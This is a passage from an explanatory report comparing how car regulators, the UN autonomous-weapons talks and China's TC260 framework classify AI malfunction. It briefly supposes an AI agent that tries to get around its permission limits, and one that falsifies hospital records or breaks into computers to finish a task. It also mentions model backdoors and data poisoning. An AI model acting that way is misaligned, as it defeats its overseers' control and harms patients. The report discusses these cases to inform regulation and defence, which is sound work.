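Uber had limited the system's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and it could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, so it could have stopped in time if the system had predicted her path correctly by then. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash, but it needed 1.4 seconds just to reach the permitted maximum deceleration.

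The system did not start braking then either. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second delay in which the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as the limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

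Volvo's own emergency brake was also off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who wrote before the NTSB had finished its work, attributed the disabled brake to engineers' fear of looking bad beside competitors. Volvo and Uber told the investigators that it was off because their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the car's brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

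The operator was looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road, and it gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had switched to one operator per car less than five months before the crash, down from a larger number, while other companies used two.

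### Whether anything malfunctioned

Probably nothing in the Uber car malfunctioned in the sense used in ISO 26262. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures, and the NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor. The one-second delay worked as Uber had designed it. The NTSB report also contains no sign of an attack.

ISO 21448 fits the crash much better, though ISO published the first, preliminary version only in January 2019. The failure to consider jaywalkers was a gap in the specification, and the changing classifications were a weakness in performance. The operator spent about a third of the drive looking down. This was foreseeable misuse, since the NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

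Uber's code followed its design when it discarded Herzberg's past positions. One could still call this a bug, because nobody at Uber wanted it, but restoring the code to its specification would not have helped. Uber had to change the design, so it made the system keep an object's history when the classification changed, allowed it to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's emergency brake on. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

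Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. A record like that provides little evidence about rare situations, which is why ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for them deliberately. The situation in this crash would not have been hard to find, because people often cross roads away from crosswalks.

Calling the crash a malfunction because nobody intended it gives a regulator little idea of what to fix. The term "functional insufficiency" at least directs attention to how the car was specified and supervised. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so that was a matter for Arizona's prosecutors. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber.

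### What the UN has adopted

International rules for cars come mostly from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. Highways News calls it the first binding international regulation for *level 3* driving, where the car drives itself in limited conditions but the driver must take over when asked. The regulation has applied since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty list.

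Regulation 157 limits the system to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so it would not have allowed a car to drive itself on the road where Herzberg died. The regulation first limited the speed to 60 km/h, but later amendments allow up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 approved much wider rules for cars that do all the driving. CTV News reported that it voted on identical requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that treaty, so they voted under a 1998 treaty that has no such mutual recognition.

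The version under the 1998 treaty took effect as a "global technical regulation" on the day of the vote. Twelve parties voted in favour and three abstained, according to the session report reproduced in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. But this version does not bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country should start the process of bringing some or all of it into national law. A country that cannot do so must notify WP.29 and give the reason. China has described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detailed requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

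The version under the 1958 treaty, Regulation 185, is legally still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's 62 member countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and take force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote in June. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, which conflicts with the treaty notice.

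### How the new rules work

An automated car must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving (2026), a European website on the technology. A carmaker might design its car to pass a fixed test of this standard and neglect everything else, so the UN rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on a safety case, the manufacturer's management of safety, and monitoring after sale, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

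Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. If Uber had claimed that its car would avoid a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk at night, it would have had to argue that the sensors detect her early enough, that the software predicts her path even if it reclassifies her, and that the brakes can then stop the car. It would have needed evidence for each step, such as simulations and track tests. Uber could have supported the claims about its sensors and brakes, but a careful reviewer would have seen that the claim about prediction was false.

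The manufacturer writes the safety case and may leave out hazards it has not thought of or would prefer not to mention. The draft guidance on the rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, offers some protection by letting an assessor run further tests, including in conditions the car was not designed for. Under the guidance, test participants should also resemble the car's real users and not just be engineers. If the car has a collision during testing, a proposed clarification would require the manufacturer to find the cause and, if the driving system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem before the car is approved.

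The rules also list behaviours of other road users, which gives the manufacturer a starting point for identifying hazards. The draft describes animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. When an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of road users, some others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. No such list can cover everything, so the manufacturer still has to look for hazards that are not on it.

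The manufacturer's *safety management system* covers how the company makes safety decisions throughout the life of the driving system, and UN News reports that auditors must check it. Such an audit could have found serious gaps at Uber, whose self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan at the time of the crash, according to Fortune. However, the UN rules cover the approval of cars for the market, and Uber's car was a prototype. The NTSB had recommended national rules for companies that test prototypes, as NHTSA (2020) noted in its reply.

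After a car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor its performance and report problems, and the car must record data relevant to safety. SAE International has proposed guidance under which "deviations, degradations, or limitations" would count as an unreasonable risk if they were frequent and severe enough. This wording covers both broken parts and functional insufficiency, so a manufacturer could not avoid reporting a dangerous pattern by arguing that nothing had broken. Every car with the same software has the same weakness, as do copies of an AI model. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

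Under the new rules, a car that can no longer drive safely must reach a "mitigated risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside. Regulation 157 already works in a similar way. The car prompts the driver to take over and, if the driver does not respond after at least ten seconds, stops with its hazard lights on.

Pulling over to stop is not always safe, though. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The experts drafting the UN guidance have not fully worked out how fallback should differ between systems that can hand control to a person and those that cannot, and they recommended leaving one explanation out until the next phase of work. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international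 motoring federation FIA, rightly calls the rules the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

### What general-purpose AI lacks

Much of this approach could work for general-purpose AI. A developer can ask whether a harmful answer came from a software bug, a weakness in the model or an attack, and it can monitor its models after release. It could also write a safety case for a hospital chatbot that only calculates drug doses. The developer could use a competent and careful pharmacist as the standard and test the chatbot on every drug the hospital uses.

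The same developer would struggle to write a safety case for a general chatbot, because it cannot say in advance what people will use it for. Automated cars have an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they are meant to drive. In Tempe, Uber's system could operate only on routes that Uber had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. Even within those limits, Uber overlooked jaywalkers. People may ask a general-purpose model about heart drugs and then have it write banking software, and they keep finding new tasks for it. A developer that doesn't know roughly what situations its model will face cannot claim to have tested a reasonable sample of them.

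Investigators would also find it harder to explain a general-purpose model's mistake. The NTSB could follow the crash second by second because Uber's software classified objects, predicted their paths and chose a response in separate steps. A large language model has no comparable record of its internal steps. Some newer "end-to-end" driving systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions, present a similar problem. WP.29's working group has put such systems on the agenda for its December 2026 meeting in The Hague, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

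Limits on an AI agent's permissions can serve as something like an operating domain, and they are easier to define than the full range of questions people might ask. A hospital that lets an agent edit its waiting list would also need to plan for interruptions, because an agent that stops halfway through reordering the list could leave some patients off it.

But an agent may try to get around its limits, whereas Uber's car had no tendency to leave its mapped area. None of the three car standards was written for a system that works well but pursues the wrong goal. ISO/SAE 21434 comes closest, if engineers treat the agent itself as the possible attacker. They would work out which computers it could reach, by what route and with how much difficulty, and then test the barriers against an agent trying to get through.

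## Autonomous weapons: malfunction in the UN talks in Geneva

Unlike a car that kills a pedestrian, a weapon that kills someone may have worked perfectly. Whether it failed depends on whether its operators meant to hit that person. Armed forces use the term *unintended engagement* for a weapon's use of force against people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In November 2026 the governments agreed to spend two more years working on an international instrument, but they did not agree on whether it would be binding.

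### How the talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on the subject and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group produced 11 guiding principles. In them it affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. It also called for risk assessments during design and testing, and for the risk of hacking to be considered. The principles are not binding. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert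 mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a Review Conference in 2021 could agree on little more than recognising them.

In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a working draft. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the type of target in advance. The definition does not mention AI, so it could also cover a weapon that follows simple programmed rules.

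The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to an unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated only the day before the group adopted its report. The December text is therefore a better guide to what most delegations had worked out than to what they finally accepted.

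### The failures that worry delegates

The December draft never uses the word "malfunction", but it refers to unintended engagements, effects that commanders cannot anticipate, biased data and *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Governments and campaigners have raised more specific failures, and some of the draft's measures would help with each.

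| Failure | Example | Relevant measure in the December draft |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | A drone takes a farmer's lorry for a rocket launcher | Limits on the types of target |
| Conditions unlike the training data | Software trained on desert images operates in snow | Tests that include realistic simulations |
| Interacting systems | Two sides' weapons react to each other faster than people can follow | Limits on duration, area and number of attacks |
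| Lost communications | Jamming cuts the operator's link before a strike | Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to disable itself |
| Escalation from an unintended engagement | A patrol boat fires on a neighbouring country's coastguard | Human judgement and control over the weapon's effects |

Some of these failures also occur in cars. A weapon that attacks a lorry because its designers never trained it on that type of lorry has what carmakers call a functional insufficiency. Weapons are harder to test than self-driving cars because soldiers disguise their vehicles, whereas other drivers don't usually try to confuse a car. An army may first encounter an enemy's new disguise in combat.

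Lost communications are also a reason to want autonomy, because a remote-controlled drone is useless when the enemy jams its radio link, while an autonomous one can carry on. But the jamming may also block an order to stop. The draft lets states choose between weapons that people can deactivate in time and weapons that destroy or disable themselves. Only the second safeguard would work reliably under jamming, and it requires the weapon to recognise when to act on it.

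An unintended engagement could also start a wider conflict. If a patrol boat fires on a foreign ship, the other government may not know whether an officer gave the order, and it may have to respond before anyone finds out. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons mentions miscalculation and escalation among their dangers. A quick, believable explanation would help, and the channel that the United States and China have agreed on for AI incidents could be used to give one.

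The danger would be greatest with nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

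### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

Air defence systems have had automatic modes for decades. The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly and can fire missiles at them. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it heading towards the Patriot crew. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

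The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence. It identified several contributing causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.
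- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing.

Only the last of these, which was in the aircraft, is a fault in the ordinary engineering sense. The classification software applied the criteria it had been given. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

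The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 flying near Karbala on 2 April. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot system had mistaken it for an Iraqi ballistic missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it attacked the target by itself.

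Human control was weak in different ways in the two cases. People approved the shot at the Tornado, but almost all their information came from the system whose output they were supposed to check. A rule that only required a person to approve each strike would have made no difference in that case. In the F/A-18 case, according to Scharre, the people in charge misunderstood what their order would set off. Under the December draft's definition, the Patriot was acting as an autonomous weapon only in this second case.

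Between the two, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Nobody was hurt, but the Patriot had identified the jet as an enemy, and the pilot's warning equipment had identified the Patriot as one.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. When sorties outnumber missiles by this much, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms. If every sortie had passed a Patriot battery and the software had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been false. The board found the system too automatic for these conditions, and recommended giving operators more control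 and changing the software, displays and training to match.

Under the December draft, states would be asked to take similar measures to reduce the risk of unintended engagements: understandable displays, clear instructions and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. These measures are sensible in view of the Patriot cases, but they mostly concern the operator, and a crew with better training and a clearer screen would still have no more than a minute to decide.

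### When the enemy causes the failure

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Malfunction is only one of the possible causes it lists, which also include software errors, human error and deliberate enemy acts such as jamming, decoys, false signals, cyberattacks and tampering with the supply chain.

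Hoffmann's classification of AI harms, by contrast, treats attacks on AI systems as intentional harm. The Pentagon's approach makes sense for a weapon because its designers know that someone will try to deceive it. A drone has to work even when the enemy interferes with it. The directive therefore requires tests against realistic opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete its attack as its commanders intended must stop or ask for further instructions. Designers must also limit the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

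But the definition doesn't establish who is to blame. Suppose an army sends out a drone to attack a fuel depot, and enemy troops feed it false location signals until it hits a hospital. The drone has failed whatever the troops intended, and the army's engineers should ask why it accepted the signals. If the troops only wanted to send it off course, they hit the hospital by accident, but if they steered it there on purpose, they may have committed a war crime.

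Conversely, a government could attack civilians deliberately and then call it a malfunction. Outsiders would struggle to disprove this if the weapon's software and records were secret. The December draft would have states set up "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. It does not provide for an outside investigator like the agency that examined Uber's fatal crash, and governments are unlikely to let one inspect their newest weapons.

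It is also unclear whether the duty to investigate would apply to a malfunction that does no harm. If a faulty weapon attacks an empty field, probably no law has been broken, although the same error might kill people the next time. The OECD's separate category for near misses would cover this event.

### Whether anyone is guilty of a malfunction

An influential argument against autonomous weapons is that they could kill civilians without anyone being guilty. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), and campaigners often call the problem an *accountability gap*.

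Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to attack tanks. The drone has passed its tests and the area seems empty of civilians, but it mistakes a school bus for a tank and kills 30 children. Punishing the drone would be pointless, and war crimes generally require intent. For example, the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. The commander intended to attack tanks. The programmers did not intend to kill anyone on the bus, and may have finished their work years before the war.

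Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths. His argument depends on the weapon making choices that commanders could not reasonably expect. If they could predict what the drone would do, they would be responsible for its attacks, as they are for artillery fire.

One reply is that this happens with ordinary weapons too. If a guided bomb with a broken fin hits a house and nobody was careless, the law treats the deaths as an accident, and it isn't obvious why an autonomous weapon should be different. The best answer is probably that the broken fin is a surprise, whereas armies know in advance that a system trained on data will sometimes make errors they cannot foresee. People who deploy it anyway are knowingly risking other people's lives. Krueger similarly complains that the word "accident" excuses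 developers who ignored an obvious danger.

The law is unsettled on whether taking such a risk is a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict for some attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge. National courts and military tribunals can also punish lesser offences, such as negligent killing or neglect of duty, so the gap is narrower in law as a whole than in the law of war crimes.

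Military law also holds commanders responsible for their troops' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about them and did not prevent or punish them. This doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to a faulty drone because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot form the intent that would make its attack a crime. The doctrine is easier to apply after the first disaster, because troops who keep launching a drone that they know tends to hit buses may be committing a crime themselves, and so may a commander who lets them.

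States, unlike individuals, can be responsible without criminal intent. Under the law of war, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations, even if no programmer is guilty of a crime. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

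This reply also has a weakness, because the law of war requires armies to take feasible precautions but does not require those precautions to work. If the army tested the drone properly and checked the area, the attack on the bus may have been lawful, so the state may owe the families nothing. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed closing this gap by making states pay for certain harms in war even without criminal fault. The EU's product rules take a similar approach to defective chatbots.

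Another reply is that the law should stop faulty weapons from reaching the battlefield. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The December draft repeats this and calls for a fresh review when a change significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. Retraining the weapon's software could count as such a change. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and a reviewer can't easily judge a system whose behaviour depends on where an army will use it.

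The draft's section on responsibility starts from the principle that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by the main campaign for a treaty, welcomed this wording. The wording rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't identify who should be held accountable in the case of the bus. The draft also requires states to ensure individual accountability "in accordance with their obligations" under the law of war, so any gap in those obligations would also be a gap in the draft.

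### Banning unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would deal with malfunction partly by banning the weapons most prone to it. In an advocacy paper, ICRC (2026) proposes prohibiting the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The ban would include weapons that target people directly and unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

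The ban on targeting people rests largely on the ethical objection to letting a machine decide to kill. It would also reduce errors, because a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his sheep or someone trying to surrender, whereas a tank looks much the same whatever its crew intends. In August 2026 the ICRC also proposed letting autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). This would include tanks but exclude a house that soldiers are using for the night, because the weapon would have to determine what was happening inside.

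A ban on unpredictable weapons would also close part of the accountability gap. At present, the commander in the school bus example can say that the drone did something nobody expected. Under the ban, saying this could amount to admitting the offence, because it would be illegal to use a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict. The unlawful act would be launching the drone, which the commander intended to do, so a court would not need to find that the commander wanted to kill the children.

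A ban on unpredictable weapons has to define how predictable a weapon must be. An army may know that a drone misidentifies one target in 200 without knowing which one. If that makes the drone unpredictable, the ban could cover almost every weapon that relies on machine learning. But if a known error rate is enough, a weapon could satisfy the ban and still kill civilians. A court or a military lawyer would have to decide how many errors are too many, for which targets and in which places. A drone that attacks ships far out at sea can make more mistakes before it hits a civilian than one that attacks vehicles in a city.

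The December draft would similarly prohibit using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The reference to existing law makes the prohibition easier for reluctant governments to accept, because they can regard it as nothing new. It also makes the prohibition weaker than what the ICRC wants. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to a second unofficial UN transcript.

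### Testing, off-switches and existing law

The United States has favoured voluntary standards. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries, but not China or Russia, had endorsed by the end of 2024. The declaration covers all military uses of AI, including software for intelligence and logistics.

Its measures are closer to ordinary engineering than the ICRC's. States should give each system well-defined uses, which play the same role as an automated car's operational design domain. They should test the system rigorously for those uses throughout its life, and check that systems which continue to learn have not lost important safety features. States should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off.

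Testing the software against the flight paths of friendly aircraft would probably have exposed the Patriot's overly broad criteria. An off-switch would have helped less, because the missile that hit the Tornado was in the air within about a minute of the alarm, and the Patriot's crew had no reason to think anything was wrong until it was too late. Off-switches suit slower weapons, such as a drone that circles for an hour before attacking.

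The declaration isn't binding, and no one checks whether countries follow it. The December draft's section on testing is similar, in that it lists measures states "should" take beyond their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to make these measures legal requirements.

Some governments think existing law is enough. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that the law of war already applies to weapons that use AI, and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions. Russia thinks each state should decide how to exercise human control, and that the weapons could help armies comply with the law. The United States also largely prefers to leave controls to individual states, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian.

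This position has some merit. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks whatever the technology, and an autonomous weapon could save civilians if it identifies targets better than a frightened young soldier would. But existing law gives little guidance on how much testing is enough, what error rate is acceptable or when an army must withdraw a weapon that has begun to malfunction. Governments that settle these questions separately will reach different answers and may not share them.

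### What the Review Conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A larger group led by Ireland had suggested 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

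*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told him. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority still backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument", which need not be binding. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

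The group of experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She is right that the mandate excludes nothing, but the deleted phrase was the part that would have committed governments to address malfunction, since a ban on unpredictable weapons is a prohibition and compulsory testing is a restriction. Either Russia or the United States can block the result again in 2028.

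The positions of some other governments are less clear. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, another summary of The Guardian's reporting, lists both among countries that opposed a new binding law in November. China told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention, but did not commit to a treaty.

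The General Assembly can act without consensus. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reported 163 votes in favour and five against, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States did not vote against the committee's first resolution on the subject in 2023, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December, and does not appear to have acted further on these weapons in the days after the conference.

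Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the supporters of a treaty would still have to negotiate one, either at the Assembly or among themselves. Other states negotiated among themselves to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty could still make their weapons harder to sell and to use alongside allies, but it would do less to help civilians whom those weapons misidentify as targets.

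## China's framework: weaknesses in the technology and dangers in its use

China's main guidance on AI safety sorts risks mainly by whether the weakness lies in the technology or in the way people use it, and less by whether anyone meant harm. The Pentagon takes a similar approach to weapons, counting jamming and decoys among the causes of failure even though an enemy uses them on purpose.

The guidance, called the AI Safety Governance Framework, comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). TC260 writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft the latest version, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

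### The 26 risks in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half are *inherent* risks, which come from the technology itself, and half are *application* risks, which come from its use.

| Where the risk arises | Risks | Main technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | Poor explainability; bias; weak robustness; stealing and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack | Make models easier to explain; follow secure development standards |
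| Inherent: data | Illegal collection; improper content and poisoning; poor annotation; leaks | Use accurate data from legitimate sources; filter out errors; protect personal data |
| Inherent: AI systems | Defects and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply chain disruption | Disclose how systems work; fix vulnerabilities; check suppliers |
| Application: cyberspace | Harmful content; deception of users and identity checks; leaks through improper use; cyberattacks; flaws passed on when people reuse a model | Protect running models from tampering; guard sensitive data |
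| Application: the real world | Threats to safety, property and the economy; crime; misuse of knowledge about weapons | Limit what each service can do; trace how people use it |
| Application: people's thinking | "Information cocoons" that show people only what suits them; propaganda | Detect false output; prevent abusive profiling |
| Application: ethics | Discrimination and inequality; disruption of the social order; AI becoming uncontrollable | Check data and outputs for discrimination; add emergency controls in key sectors |

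"Unreliable output" means hallucination. In an adversarial attack, someone designs an input that misleads the model, as in the experiment that showed a Tesla could be steered into oncoming traffic. Tampering means changing the model itself, for example by adding a hidden backdoor. TC260 groups the three together because they all depend on a weakness in the model, even though hallucinations are accidental and the other two are deliberate. It also prescribes much the same remedy for all three, which is to develop models to security standards that remove flaws and make them more robust.

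Other remedies match their risks less well. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, version 1.0 prescribes a mechanism to prevent tampering with the model, which would not stop a hacker from using an intact one. It also classes hallucinations in medical diagnosis as an application risk, but the technical measure it assigns to them is meant to prevent work on weapons of mass destruction by tracing how people use AI, which would not protect a patient from getting the wrong dose.

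The framework also lists foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software among the inherent risks, and the entry remains in version 3.0. Dependence on foreign chips is a weakness, but a foreign government's decision to restrict them is hardly a flaw in an AI system. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, argues that the United States defines AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China defines it as technology escaping the order of the state and society, with American export controls as one of the causes.

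Version 2.0 added a third category, *derivative* risks, for the effects of large-scale AI use on society and the environment. In *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists job losses, energy demand, worsening bias and threats to education among these risks. Version 1.0 had treated discrimination and disruption of the social order as application risks. The new category is close to what the International AI Safety Report calls systemic risks.

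### Three events under both schemes

The Chinese scheme and a scheme based on intent agree about some events and disagree about others.

| Event | Sorted by intent | China's version 1.0 | China's version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a legal precedent | Malfunction | Inherent: unreliable output | Inherent: hallucination |
| Someone poisons a training dataset | Deliberate attack | Inherent: improper content and poisoning | Inherent: data poisoning |
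| An agent exceeds its instructions | Malfunction | No clear entry | Inherent: behaviour that departs from expectations; sometimes an application or derivative risk too |

When an AI system invents a legal precedent, the event is easy to classify unless the lawyer knows the precedent is false and cites it anyway. Sorting by intent would then classify the event as misuse. Under China's framework, the hallucination would still be an inherent risk, and the lawyer's deception would be a separate application risk.

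The schemes disagree most clearly about poisoned data. If someone planted false drug doses on websites that a company uses to train a hospital chatbot, Hoffmann's classification would call this an attack. Version 1.0 puts it in the same entry as false or biased material that nobody planted. Sharing an entry is reasonable at first, because the company has to find and remove the wrong doses however they got there. But the company also needs to know whether an attacker was responsible, because an attacker can plant more. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives poisoning its own entry, which also covers tampering with the documents, web pages and stored memories that a system uses after its release.

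The agent that falsified hospital records to shorten a waiting list is harder to place. Version 3.0 lists models breaking rules to complete a task as an inherent risk, which would cover this case. But the agent may also have misunderstood what its user wanted, which is listed as an application risk. If it broke into a computer, another application risk would apply, that of an agent with a legitimate task spontaneously forming an "intent" to attack. Sorting risks by where they arise therefore does not remove the question of intent, because TC260 here attributes intent to the machine.

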